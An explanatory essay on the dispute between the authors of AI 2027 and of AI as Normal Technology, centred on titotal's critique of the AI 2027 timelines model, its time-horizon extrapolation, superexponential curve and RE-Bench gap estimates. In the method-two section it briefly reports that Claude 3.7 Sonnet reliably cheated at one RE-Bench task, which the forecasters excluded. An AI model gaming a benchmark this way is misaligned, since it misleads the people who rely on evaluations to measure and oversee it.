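# The methodological dispute between the authors of AI 2027 and of AI as Normal Technology

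## Who argued with whom, and about what?

*AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology*, both published in April 2025, are widely read accounts of the future of artificial intelligence. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) present a month-by-month scenario in which AI systems surpass humans at every task by the end of 2027. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue that AI will change the world roughly as electricity did, profoundly but over decades. The two groups later argued with each other in print and in person. A separate dispute began in June 2025, when titotal (2025), a pseudonymous computational physicist who belongs to neither group, criticized the scenario's accompanying forecasting model in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*.

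The participants disagree about method at least as much as about dates. They dispute which past trends help predict a technology nobody has built yet, and whether writing dated scenarios about it is useful.

### AI 2027 and the time-horizon trend

*AI 2027* appeared on 3 April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Eli Lifland, a forecaster who ranks first on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's all-time leaderboard, wrote the scenario with Thomas Larsen, who founded the Center for AI Policy, and Romeo Dean, then a student at Harvard. Scott Alexander, a blogger, volunteered to turn their material into a readable story.

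The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* predicts that superhuman AI will have an impact over the next decade "exceeding that of the Industrial Revolution". The mechanism is AI that does AI research. In the story, a fictional company called OpenBrain trains its models mainly to speed up its own research. By early 2026, AI helps its researchers make algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast as they would without it. In March 2027 the company has a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task its best engineer can do, much faster and more cheaply. It runs 200,000 copies, and algorithmic progress goes four times as fast as it would without AI. OpenBrain then uses this workforce to train AIs in what they still lack, such as judgement about which experiments to run, and the improved AIs speed up the research again. This loop is usually called recursive self-improvement. The story has two alternative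 endings, one with a race between companies and countries and one with a slowdown.

The title AI 2027 has caused some confusion. 2027 was the authors' single most likely year at publication, but their medians were later, as they explained in a note added to the site in November 2025. They also thought that going from an AI research engineer to AI that outperforms everyone at everything could plausibly happen about five times slower or faster than in the story. They still chose a concrete story with dates so that people could check years later who was right, which is hard to do with vague claims.

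AI 2027 relied on a separate forecast for the date of the superhuman coder, and that forecast relied on measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR records how long skilled people take to complete a set of software and research tasks, and has AI systems attempt the same tasks. For each system, METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the time the humans needed. The system's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses a chosen success rate, usually 50% or 80%. For example, an AI with an 80% time horizon of one hour has an 80% chance of success on tasks that take a skilled person an hour. The time horizon doesn't measure how long the AI itself works, and the AIs in METR's data were on average about five times faster than the people.

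In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) took from METR's 2025 report the 80% time horizon of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was 15 minutes, and the trend in 50% time horizons. These had doubled about every 7 months from 2019 to 2025, but about every 3.5 months from 2024 onward, although the faster rate was based on few data points. Lifland and Jurkovic settled on 4.5 months as the current doubling time. titotal noted that METR's human testers were not top experts and did not know the tasks beforehand, and that the AIs' time horizons would have been shorter if measured against experts who knew the tasks. The trend also rested on only 11 data points, and METR itself fitted only steady doubling to them.

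Exponential growth has a constant doubling time and makes a straight line on a chart with a logarithmic scale. In superexponential growth, the doubling time shrinks and the line bends upward. Lifland assigned a 45% probability to each, while Jurkovic assigned 50% to exponential and 40% to superexponential growth. Both put the remaining 10% on growth that slows down. In their superexponential case, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

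Different assumptions about doubling time can shift the forecast by years. Ten doublings carry a time horizon from 15 minutes to 256 hours, a little over six weeks of full-time work. At a constant 4.5 months per doubling, they take 45 months, from March 2025 to December 2028. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, they take about 29 months and end in August 2027. With the longer-run doubling time of 7 months, held constant, they end in January 2031. All three dates start from the same measurement, and none includes the effect of AI speeding up AI research, which the full model adds. Much of the later dispute over the model is about which of these trends the data support.

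### AI as Normal Technology and its four stages

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are computer scientists at Princeton University, known for *AI Snake Oil*, a book on inflated claims about AI. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published their essay on 15 April 2025, twelve days after *AI 2027* appeared. The essay was not a reply to *AI 2027*. The two later explained in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that a symposium at the Institute had determined the publication date.

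*AI as Normal Technology* counts even transformative technologies such as electricity and the internet as "normal". The paper uses the phrase "normal technology" to describe present AI, to predict its foreseeable future, and to prescribe treating it as a tool that people can and should keep under control. It argues that this requires neither drastic policy nor a technical breakthrough, and it describes the usual concept of "superintelligence", AI far beyond human ability, as incoherent. The paper presents this view as the median outcome, without giving probabilities.

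The core of the argument is a causal chain. An advance in AI matters to society only after it has passed through several stages, each with its own speed limit. The original essay distinguishes invention, innovation, adoption and diffusion. In slides for a World Bank conference Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, set out four stages with an example for each:

- **Invention:** new methods that raise what AI can do. His example is the large language model.
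- **Products:** applications that someone can actually use, such as a code editor with AI built in.
- **Early adoption:** individuals learn what the product is good for. Some people now make simple apps for themselves with AI.
- **Adaptation:** organisations, laws and habits rearrange themselves around the technology. Narayanan's example is "extreme personalization", presumably software made to order for each user.

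Diffusion, in the broad sense, covers early adoption and adaptation. It differs from deployment, which only makes a capability available to users. A company can deploy a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but that doesn't determine how many of them use it, for how long, or for what.

A different obstacle slows each stage. At the product stage, it is often the need to learn from the real world. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess from self-play in hours, since losing a game does no harm. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of driving, collecting data and driving better, but this took over two decades because safety limited how far each round could go beyond the last. At the adaptation stage, the obstacle is usually other people. American air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although everyone can see the drawbacks.

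Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical case is electrification, which they take from the economist Paul David. For nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central generating station, electric dynamos had no visible effect on productivity statistics. Factory owners who switched to electricity gained little until they redesigned the whole building around the production line, which required new ways of organising, hiring and training workers. Better dynamos would not have sped this up much. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same of better AI models, so they say neither a disappointing model release nor a breakthrough should change anyone's opinion of their thesis much.

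A reader of *AI 2027* will have an obvious objection here. A dynamo cannot redesign the factory, but a sufficiently capable AI perhaps could.

### The dispute over the model

titotal published the critique on 19 June 2025. It covers only the timelines forecast, about 300 lines of code plus the explanation of it, and leaves alone the rest of *AI 2027*, including what happens after the superhuman coder arrives. The people on the receiving end were therefore mainly Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, who had made the forecast and who is not one of the scenario's five authors.

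titotal charged that the structure of the model had little justification, that nobody had properly checked it against past data, and that the write-up misdescribed parts of the code. Behind these lay a complaint about presentation. titotal had no objection to rough models or to science fiction. The objection was to a rough model that readers took for rigorous research, attached to a gripping story, and on which some of them were basing life decisions.

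The exchange was friendlier than the critique's title suggests. Lifland checked a draft of the critique for factual errors and promised several changes to the model's write-up. After publication he replied for himself and Kokotajlo, acknowledged a few mistakes and offered titotal a $500 bounty for finding them. But he maintained that superhuman coders by 2027 remained a serious possibility and that publishing a model at that level of polish had been reasonable. He had released a revised version with later dates before the critique came out. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced the model with the *AI Futures Model* (2025), which puts the full automation of coding about 3 to 5 years later than the old one did. Lifland was still discussing the scenario's premises in August 2026, on episode *50* (2026) of AXRP, a podcast about risks from AI.

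### The dispute over the causal picture

Narayanan and Kapoor took no part in the argument about curves, and had little reason to. If their account is right, even a perfect forecast of the superhuman coder would only tell us when it will be invented. Even if everything titotal said about the code were right, AI might still transform the world by 2030 for reasons the model failed to capture. titotal offered no rival forecast, and mentioned only in passing that a "software-only singularity" (runaway progress through better algorithms alone) will not work. None of titotal's objections to the model depend on that claim.

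The two disputes overlap on one point, the value of AI tests. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that benchmarks have poor construct validity, meaning that they don't measure what people think they measure, just as a bar exam is a poor measure of the ability to practise law. titotal raised a similar doubt about time horizons, which might rise without limit and still not capture something essential to a good AI researcher.

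The two groups first argued directly in conversation, when Kokotajlo debated Kapoor and Narayanan separately and Lifland debated Kapoor. In July 2025 the AI Futures Project published a long written reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, which Narayanan and Kapoor attribute to Alexander. Alexander disputes six claims he finds in *AI as Normal Technology*: that advanced AI will spread slowly, that strict speed limits bind AI progress, that superintelligence is meaningless or impossible, that humans can control AI without first giving it the right goals, that one can set "speculative" risks aside, and that one need not prepare for risks that are not immediate. On the first, he points out that people do not need their employer's permission to use a chatbot. He also argues that AI is so general, and in some ways so like a person, that it fits into existing work as a paralegal fits into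 a law office. His main disagreement, however, is over recursive self-improvement. He expects it within two to ten years, and expects the resulting AI to make calculations about AI's limits irrelevant.

Narayanan and Kapoor responded on 9 September 2025 with "A guide to understanding AI as normal technology", but declined to go point by point. They wrote that Alexander mostly "talks past us". They had said little about self-improvement because they think the bottlenecks to building and deploying powerful AI lie outside the system, and an AI cannot remove them by improving its own design. In a footnote, they admit that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if someone achieves self-improvement. They also rejected the format of *AI 2027*. The *AI 2027* team had asked them what 2027 would look like, and they answered that it would look pretty much like 2025. When pressed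 for a scenario for 2035 or 2045, they refused because they think such scenarios make sense only to someone who already shares the other side's worldview.

If each side can say that the other's questions presuppose the wrong picture, neither has to answer any. Both seem to have noticed this problem. In July 2025, Kapoor, Larsen and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini took part in a two-day workshop at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The participants looked for firm disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. Carlini then drafted a joint essay, which he finished with Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen, Narayanan and Kapoor. Asterisk published it as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* on 12 November 2025. Alexander and Dean are not among its authors.

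### How a criticism can end

Most of the charges are independent of one another, so a general verdict on who won would be of little use. Each charge can end in one of four ways.

A criticism is *conceded* when the person criticised has accepted it in writing. Lifland, for example, agreed to delete one argument for superexponential growth after titotal showed that it counted against such growth. The acceptance must be in writing because reports of spoken concessions usually come from the opponent. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that Kokotajlo granted on a podcast that the social predictions in one of his earlier scenarios were wrong overall. He may well have done so, but their recollection does not meet this standard. Someone who concedes a detail may also still hold the conclusion.

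A criticism is *answered* when the person criticised responds with a reason or a correction. Restating the original position does not count. For example, titotal objected that the 10% shrinkage in doubling times was a fixed number with no uncertainty. Lifland gave it a range in his revised model, and titotal called the change a clear improvement.

Other criticisms are *borne out* or *contradicted* by later evidence, whatever anyone has said about them since. Alexander wrote in July 2025 that the figures he had quoted for AI use by doctors, lawyers and programmers were the lowest they would ever be, which can be checked against later surveys. The rest are *open*. Some need more data, while others, such as the charge that superintelligence is an incoherent idea, may depend on definitions that no measurement will settle.

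## How did the AI 2027 timelines model arrive at its dates?

The forecast predicts when the leading AI company will have a superhuman coder in internal use, perhaps before the public hears of it. Under Lifland and Jurkovic's definition, the company could use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers, and each agent would finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The agents only have to implement experiments, not decide which ones are worth running. The forecast assumes no war, pandemic, supply disruption or deliberate slowdown.

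AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, a separate document, assumes that a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027 and puts superintelligence about a year later.

Lifland and Jurkovic used two methods to estimate when a superhuman coder would arrive. Their write-up contains almost no equations, so titotal had to reconstruct most of them from the code and the verbal descriptions.

### Method one: extend the time horizon

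The first method starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% time horizon of 15 minutes. The endpoint is the time horizon at which an AI would count as a superhuman coder. Of the two forecasters, Jurkovic, then at Harvard and a part-time intern at METR, set it at 1.5 months, while Lifland set it at 10 years.

Lifland thought an AI that could fairly consistently do real coding tasks that take the best humans six months should be able to automate large projects. He raised the threshold to ten years for METR's tasks because they are easier than real work in some ways, such as how much feedback they give. METR's human testers were also new to the code, and on issues from METR's own repositories they had taken 5 to 18 times longer than insiders. Jurkovic gave more weight to the fact that the human testers had a time horizon of only about 90 minutes on METR's tasks. An AI might therefore outperform people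 at much of their coding well before its time horizon reached years.

These are all working times, at 2,000 hours per year. Jurkovic's 1.5 months is 250 hours, which is 1,000 times the starting horizon, or about 10 doublings. Lifland's 10 years is 20,000 hours, or about 16.3 doublings.

How long the doublings take depends on the curve. If H₀ is the starting horizon and T₀ the initial doubling time, the exponential version gives the horizon H after time t as

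H = H₀ × 2^(t/T₀)

and n doublings simply take n × T₀. In the superexponential version the second doubling takes 0.9 T₀, the third 0.81 T₀, and so on. Adding up this series gives the time for n doublings:

t = T₀ × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1

The subexponential version makes each doubling take 10% longer. Its formula is t = T₀ × (1.1ⁿ − 1) / 0.1.

With T₀ at 4.5 months and a start in March 2025, the three curves reach the two thresholds at these times, before any allowance for AI speeding up AI research:

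| Curve | Jurkovic's threshold (1.5 months) | Lifland's threshold (10 years) |
|---|---|---|
| Superexponential | 29 months (August 2027) | 37 months (April 2028) |
| Exponential | 45 months (December 2028) | 73 months (April 2031) |
| Subexponential | 71 months (February 2031) | 168 months (early 2039) |

The thresholds differ by a factor of 80. That difference moves the date by more than two years on the exponential curve, but by only about eight months on the superexponential curve. Lifland's full uncertainty range for the threshold, from 1 month to 1,200 years, moves the date by only about 13 months on the superexponential curve.

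The reason is visible in the formula. As n grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero and t approaches T₀/0.1, which is 45 months. Infinitely many doublings fit into that time. Solved for the horizon, the equation becomes

H = H₀ × (1 − 0.1t/T₀)^(−6.58)

and the term in brackets reaches zero in December 2028, when the horizon becomes infinite. The exponential curve has only just got to 1.5 months of work by then. Every threshold, however high, falls before December 2028 on the superexponential curve, and the starting point makes no difference to that limit either. titotal credits a Reddit user, mambo-12345, with a striking test of this. The user changed the starting horizon in the simulation from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The single most likely arrival date was still the middle of 2026, although the median moved out to 2035.

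METR's data affect the dates through the doubling time. If T₀ were 9 months instead of 4.5, every interval in the table would double. But Lifland and Jurkovic chose the 10% shrinkage that makes the curve superexponential, and the dates are sensitive to it. At 5%, the curve would take 36 months to reach Jurkovic's threshold and 51 months to reach Lifland's. At 15%, it would take 24 and 28 months.

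The probabilities assigned to the curves were also judgements. On the AXRP podcast, Lifland recalled thinking that growth should probably be superexponential. But he wasn't sure there was much empirical support for this, and several other people seemed to disagree, so he gave the two main curves similar weight.

The forecasters then make two smaller corrections to method one. They add about 4 months because an AI that can do the work still has to become fast and cheap enough to meet the definition. They subtract about 1.2 months because the forecast is about companies' internal models, which are ahead of the public models METR tests.

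### Letting AI speed up AI research

The table above is based on AI progress continuing at its 2024 pace. Lifland and Jurkovic expected AI to speed up AI research before the superhuman coder arrived, and they modeled this speedup in every run of both methods, including the "exponential" ones.

The model measures the remaining distance in months of progress at the 2024 rate. Call the total P and the part already covered p. The speed of algorithmic progress, v, then rises from a present value m₀ to a final value m₁:

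v = m₀ × (m₁/m₀)^(p/P)

Jurkovic guessed that AI tools were already making algorithmic progress 3 to 30% faster, so m₀ is about 1.1. His central estimate for the speed once a superhuman coder exists was 5.5 times the unassisted rate, and Lifland's was 8.5 times. These speedups apply only to algorithms. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed that half of AI progress in 2024 came from better algorithms and half from more computing power, which AI researchers writing code do not directly increase. The overall speed is therefore (v + 1)/2, the average of the algorithmic speed, v, and the unchanged speed for computing power, 1.

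The simulation moves forward one day at a time. On the first day, v is 1.1 and the overall speed is 1.05, so one calendar day brings 1.05 days of progress. That progress raises v slightly for the second day. By the end, with Lifland's numbers, each calendar day brings 4.75 days of progress.

At these central values, the speedups shorten the wait to about 52% of its original length for Lifland and 60% for Jurkovic. Lifland's exponential case, 73 months plus 4 for cost and speed, shrinks to about 40 months and ends in mid-2028 after subtracting the internal head start. His superexponential case ends in late 2026. Jurkovic's exponential case ends in mid-2027 and his superexponential case in autumn 2026. With a low enough threshold, the plain doubling trend and the research speedup are therefore enough to reach 2027 without the superexponential curve. titotal objected that the label "exponential"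 was misleading because the speedup makes the curve bend upward in calendar time.

In December 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic disclosed an error in the speedup formula. They had meant to apply exponential growth only to the extra speed contributed by AI (v − 1), but the code applied it to all of v. Halfway to a superhuman coder, with m₀ at 1.1 and m₁ at 8.5, the code made algorithmic progress 3.06 times as fast instead of the intended 1.87. They estimated that the error shifted the model's median by about nine months.

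Spending on computing power cannot keep growing at its recent rate forever, so the forecasters halved the rate at which it adds to progress in the model from 2029. They did much the same for human researchers from about 2028, because they expected the research workforce to be growing more slowly by then. These changes hardly affect the early dates but push the late ones back, because a run that doesn't reach the milestone in the 2020s has to continue at a slower pace.

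### Method two: RE-Bench, then the gaps

Lifland put significantly more weight on the second method. The first method uses a single number, the threshold, to account for every difference between METR's tidy tasks and real work. He preferred to list the differences and estimate each one.

Method two starts with RE-Bench, a METR benchmark of realistic AI research engineering tasks, such as writing training scripts or making code run faster. Lifland and Jurkovic used five of its seven tasks. They dropped one because a model could succeed at it by luck, and another because Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated at it. The median human score was 0.12 after two hours and 0.66 after eight. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the best AI score, about 0.6, using a procedure that takes the best of several attempts. The forecasters considered the benchmark saturated at 1.5, roughly what they thought the best human would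 average.

The forecasters estimated the saturation date by fitting a logistic curve, which rises in an S shape and levels off, to the record scores over time. They had to assume the score at which the curve levels off, and chose about 2. The fit gave a date in 2026. The simulation, however, takes the saturation date from ranges the forecasters set by judgement. Lifland's range runs from September 2025 to January 2031, and Jurkovic's from August 2025 to November 2026.

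The model then runs a shorter version of the time-horizon calculation. Lifland guessed that an AI able to saturate RE-Bench would succeed at about 60% of eight-hour tasks. METR had found that going from 50% to 80% reliability cuts the time horizon fivefold, so for the smaller step from 60% to 80% he divided eight hours by about 3.5 to get an 80% horizon of roughly 2.5 hours. The target is an AI that can do software projects of up to about a month, with clear instructions and tests to check its work. Both forecasters gave this threshold a range of 8 to 1,000 hours, centred on about 90.

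Going from 2.5 to 90 hours takes only about five doublings. The forecasters estimated a doubling time of around 3 months at that stage, partly because the trend might have sped up by then. Five doublings then take about 15 months on the exponential curve and 12 on the superexponential one. The choice of curve therefore shifts Lifland's date by three months, compared with three years in method one.

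An AI at this level can still only do well-specified projects in fairly small codebases. The remaining gaps cover what it would have to learn on the way to replacing a company's engineers. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, supplied a third set of estimates. These are the central values in months, at the 2024 rate of progress:

| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon, from RE-Bench saturation to month-long projects | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
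| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without tests or detailed instructions | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several interacting projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to frontier AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything overlooked | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

Some of these estimates rest on trends. For the cost and speed gap, Lifland looked at how fast the price of a given level of AI performance had been falling. Others are closer to educated guesses. For working without feedback, he estimated how much an AI loses when it can no longer try many solutions and keep the best. He raised that estimate because real tasks are much harder to check, and lowered it because an AI that can handle huge projects will already have learned to cope with poor feedback. He then asked OpenAI's o3-mini to combine the ranges and got 0.8 to 45 months, which seemed roughly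 right to him, so he used it.

Lifland's column adds up to 42.5 months. Starting from his central saturation date, which titotal's reconstruction puts about 1.8 years after the start, the coder would arrive around the middle of 2030 at the 2024 pace. The speedups cut the 42.5 months roughly in half and bring the date back to late 2028. These figures use central values only. When titotal ran the full simulation with Lifland's parameters and no speedups, the median was four years later. Method two therefore gets its early dates mainly from AI speeding up AI research, while method one gets them mainly from the superexponential curve.

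The dates depend just as much on the gap estimates. In *Superhuman coding in AI 2027*, FutureSearch endorsed the second method and praised it for being grounded in data, yet its own median was January 2032. Its forecasters expected the time-horizon step to be shorter than Lifland did, but they were much more pessimistic about large codebases, work without feedback, and anything the list had left out.

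### From single estimates to a range of dates

The calculations so far use one value for each parameter. The actual model picks a random value from a range for most parameters and computes an arrival date. It repeats this thousands of times, and the forecast is the spread of the resulting dates.

Most of the ranges are lognormal distributions, which means that the logarithm of the parameter follows a bell curve. The forecasters specify two bounds with an 80% chance of containing the true value, and the median is the bounds' geometric mean. Lifland's median threshold of 10 years, for example, is 120 times his lower bound of 1 month and one 120th of his upper bound of 1,200 years. For the initial doubling time, both forecasters used 2.5 to 9 months. Every run used the same starting horizon of 15 minutes and the same shrinkage of 10%.

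In method two, the draws for the different gaps are correlated, because if one of these skills is hard for AI, the others probably are too. This produces more runs where all the gaps close quickly, and more where they all close slowly, than independent draws would.

Lognormal distributions have long upper tails, so adding several of them together makes the median of the total larger than the sum of the medians, as titotal noted. A run with every parameter at its central value is only an approximation to the model's median. It is a useful one, because it shows what each assumption does. The published medians, with 80% ranges in brackets, were these:

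| | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method one, time horizon | 2027 (2025 to 2039) | 2027 (2025 to 2033) | none |
| Method two, RE-Bench and gaps | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025 to 2044) | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |
| All things considered | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026 to 2040) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

The last row is each forecaster's own judgement after allowing for influences outside the models, such as geopolitics and the economy. The write-up doesn't explain how they made this adjustment, although it moved Lifland's median by two to three years.

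Long upper tails also make the median later than the most likely year. In Lifland's method two, more runs ended in 2027 than in any other year, but half of all runs ended after December 2028. His method one peaked in 2026 and had a median of August 2027.

### What the dates were for

The AI 2027 scenario largely came before the timelines model. Lifland said on AXRP that he and his co-authors began writing it in early 2024 with a date near Kokotajlo's median at the time. Kokotajlo thought AI was already very good at most things other than long tasks with many steps, and that a few more orders of magnitude of training on such tasks might be enough. He also could not find a benchmark that, if its trend continued, would remain unsaturated after 2027, or perhaps even 2026.

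METR's time-horizon report and the timelines model both came late in the project, when moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have meant a lot of rewriting. Lifland described the timelines and takeoff forecasts mainly as an explanation of the team's reasoning, though the takeoff forecast did affect how far apart the story's later milestones are. The modelling also changed some minds, including Lifland's. His median for broadly superhuman AI was in the mid-2030s a year before publication, and around 2031 after METR's report and his work on the simple forecast.

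So the model was meant to show that a superhuman coder in 2027 was plausible, not that 2027 was the team's median. The forecasters' later reply, *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, defends the modelling by comparing it to wargames about an invasion of Taiwan, which can prepare people for a conflict without predicting its course. It also argues that combining intuition with modelling is better than using intuition alone.

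It is much easier to defend 2027 as a plausible date than as the median, and someone could reject every central estimate in the model and still give 2027 a 10% chance. But the model gave the next few years a substantial probability. In method one, much of that probability came from the superexponential curve, whose central runs finished before 2027 began.

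## Was the superexponential curve justified?

titotal's most serious objections concern the superexponential curve. The argument over it runs together three claims: that time horizons will at some point grow faster than exponentially, that this formula describes how they will do so, and that the formula deserved almost half the probability in the forecast. Someone can accept that growth will accelerate and still reject both the formula and its weight.

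### Why the curve reaches infinity

With the central values, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into 45 months. In the first half of that period, the horizon grows from 15 minutes to about 24 hours of human work. The second half covers every longer horizon, whether a week or a billion years. The formula breaks down after 45 months, and titotal got a complex number when entering the year 2030.

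titotal accepted that this doesn't make the formula wrong. A curve can be a good approximation for a few years and useless afterwards, and the model stops using this one when the AI reaches the superhuman-coder threshold. But it is an odd curve, and few people would think of it first on hearing the word "superexponential", so titotal wanted strong evidence for it.

The time the curve takes to reach infinity is the initial doubling time divided by the shrinkage per doubling. The forecasters' range for the initial doubling time gives 25 to 90 months, before allowing for AI speeding up research. The shrinkage matters just as much, but they kept it fixed. With an initial doubling time of 4.5 months, the curve reaches infinity in 90 months if the shrinkage is 5% and in 30 months if it is 15%. titotal thought it "crazy" to model no uncertainty in the shrinkage, and complained that the write-up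 didn't explain why it was 10%.

This also explains the odd result of the Reddit user's test, in which starting at 15 nanoseconds left the most likely date in 2026 but moved the median to 2035. The 36 extra doublings barely delayed the superexponential runs but added 13 years to the exponential ones, before accounting for any research speedup. Fewer than half of the runs were superexponential, so the median fell among the slower, exponential runs.

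Lifland replies in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* that the test changed the starting time horizon but not the doubling time, which should have changed with it. He thinks the ease of the next doubling depends on how capable the AI already is. If an AI with a 15-minute horizon has a doubling time of 4.5 months, a much weaker AI on the same curve must have a much longer one. For an AI with a 15-nanosecond horizon, the doubling time would be about 16 years, and reaching an infinite horizon would take about 163 years.

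That answers the test. It doesn't explain why the doubling time should shrink by 10%, or why it should shrink at all.

### Two arguments from the data

The April write-up gave four arguments for superexponential growth. Two of them appealed to what AI companies had recently been doing, and neither survived.

One argument was about the delay between finishing a model and releasing it. OpenAI reportedly released GPT-4 seven months after completing its pre-training, the first main stage of training, whereas Grok 3 came out after about one month. Lifland and Jurkovic thought that allowing for the shrinking delay would make the trend look more superexponential. titotal pointed out that it would more likely do the opposite. If companies release two models two years apart, the first after a seven-month delay and the second after a one-month delay, they finished them two and a half years apart, so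 the improvement took six months longer than the time between releases.

This shows only that growth was slower, and slower growth can still accelerate. If the delay had shrunk at a steady rate, the correction would make the trend less steep without changing its curvature. But the delays seemed to have shrunk recently, so the correction would remove some of the recent speedup. titotal also doubted the premise, because METR had tested the released GPT-4, which had probably improved during those seven months. Lifland agreed to remove the argument.

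The other argument was the faster doubling METR had found since 2024. Lifland and Jurkovic suggested that companies had started training their models much more on long, multi-step tasks. titotal replied that this could just as well have moved AI onto a faster exponential trend. It could also have been a one-time boost, as METR itself had warned, after which growth would slow again.

Lifland now agrees that the speedup is weak evidence. On AXRP he said that citing it felt a bit like cheating, because he would expect superexponential growth eventually regardless of the recent data. But those few data points affect the date, because they are the main reason the initial doubling time was 4.5 months. With METR's longer-run figure of 7 months, the same curve reaches infinity in January 2031 instead of December 2028.

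### Would a superhuman AI have an infinite time horizon?

The third argument was that an AI better than people at everything should have an infinite time horizon. An exponential curve never reaches infinity, so growth would have to become superexponential at some point. Only this argument, of the four, supported a curve that reaches infinity, and in April Lifland and Jurkovic did not fully endorse it. They wrote that it was unclear whether horizons would ever become infinite, because METR grades an AI on how often it succeeds, regardless of how well people do. If success keeps falling as tasks get longer, the horizon stays finite.

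titotal rejected the idea outright. Taken literally, an infinite horizon would mean succeeding at a task that takes a person an infinite amount of time.

By December 2025 Lifland was defending the argument with more confidence. In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* he says that METR measures a task by how long it takes people who succeed at it, so an infinite 80% horizon only requires an AI to succeed at least 80% of the time on tasks of any length that people can do. METR's own report made the same point. Lifland says people who find infinite horizons absurd are usually thinking of a task's intrinsic difficulty, such as its number of steps, and by that measure there will always be some task too difficult for a given AI.

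Lifland supports this with a thought experiment about human programmers who work 100 times as fast as normal. If a programmer at normal speed has a 1.6% chance of finishing a task in the allotted time, a sped-up one can make 100 attempts, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.984¹⁰⁰, or about 80%. At a million times normal speed, a chance of 1.6 in a million per attempt would give about the same result. The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and that the programmer can tell when one has worked. The second assumption might hold for software with good tests, but recognising success could be much of the work in a ten-year project with vague goals.

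Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, pointed out to Lifland another problem with how METR measures tasks. METR bases a task's length only on how long it takes the people who complete it. Suppose only one person in 10,000 can do a kind of task, and that person needs an hour. An AI that succeeds 30% of the time is far better than people in general, yet its 50% horizon on such tasks is below one hour. Lifland agreed that this was unintuitive. He prefers a definition in which the person doing the task always finishes eventually, even if they have to try everything.

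With that definition, I think a reader who expects AI to surpass people at all coding should also expect superexponential growth eventually. Lifland has answered titotal on this point, at least for anyone who shares that expectation. But the argument assumes that a superhuman AI will arrive and infers what the curve must do by then. It doesn't help to predict when a superhuman coder will arrive, which is what the forecast used the curve for. Growth could stay close to exponential for decades and bend upward just before that arrival. Lifland concedes that this is conceivable, but his best guess is a more gradual transition.

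### Do longer tasks need fewer new skills?

The remaining argument does bear on when growth might accelerate. Lifland and Jurkovic thought people find the step from one-month to two-month tasks smaller than the step from one-day to two-day tasks. Elsewhere, they guessed that going from one week to one year might be about twice as easy as going from one hour to one week. Each jump is roughly six doublings, and 0.9⁶ is about 0.53, so the guess fits the 10% shrinkage per doubling.

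titotal checked that arithmetic and accepted it, but doubted the guess. An amateur might get through a week-long programming job by following tutorials and copying code, whereas a year-long job needs someone with years of experience. For language models the problem should be worse, because they learn from huge numbers of examples, and far more examples and tutorials exist for short tasks than for long ones. titotal wanted an actual measurement of difficulty showing that each doubling is 10% easier.

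Lifland later explained in more detail his intuition that a given amount of progress will produce more doublings once an AI is working on long tasks. A long project involves repeatedly breaking the work into parts, trying one, noticing whether it has failed, and either trying again or changing the plan. An AI that gets better at this loop gets better at every long project, and at many points within each one. Short tasks depend more on separate pieces of knowledge. Learning to fix one kind of bug in two minutes doesn't help much with another kind.

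He also estimated how hard different jumps in project length would be, without looking at what his estimates would imply for the curve. They implied that each doubling is about 7% easier than the last between hours and weeks, and about 30% easier between weeks and years. The 30% figure is extreme, because it means that going from one-year to four-year projects takes only about an eighth as much progress as going from one-week to four-week projects.

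This reply gives a mechanism that could make long tasks easier to learn, but it doesn't provide the measurement titotal asked for. The numbers are one programmer's impressions of his own work, and Lifland says they are not very strong evidence. He also doesn't address the shortage of long worked examples, even though the April write-up had mentioned a similar worry, that each new horizon might require large amounts of training on tasks of that length. The argument will remain open until someone measures how much training each doubling takes.

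### From 1,000 to 10,000 work-years in five weeks

After Lifland's first reply in June 2025, titotal further objected that, with the central values, the curve takes the horizon from 1,000 to 10,000 work-years in about five weeks. This matches the formula, under which the horizon reaches 1,000 work-years after 23 doublings, or about 41 months, and by then doubles every 12 days. The next tenfold increase takes 3.3 doublings, or 36 days.

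titotal asked what could possibly cause this. On METR's tests, an AI's 50% horizon is about four times its 80% horizon. If that ratio holds, an AI that succeeds at 80% of 1,000-year tasks succeeds at only about 40% of 10,000-year tasks. Five weeks later, its successor would succeed at 80% of them. A company can't add much computing power, data or staff in five weeks, and algorithmic breakthroughs don't arrive on a schedule. An AI working 30 times as fast as a person would need 33 years just to finish one of the 1,000-year tasks.

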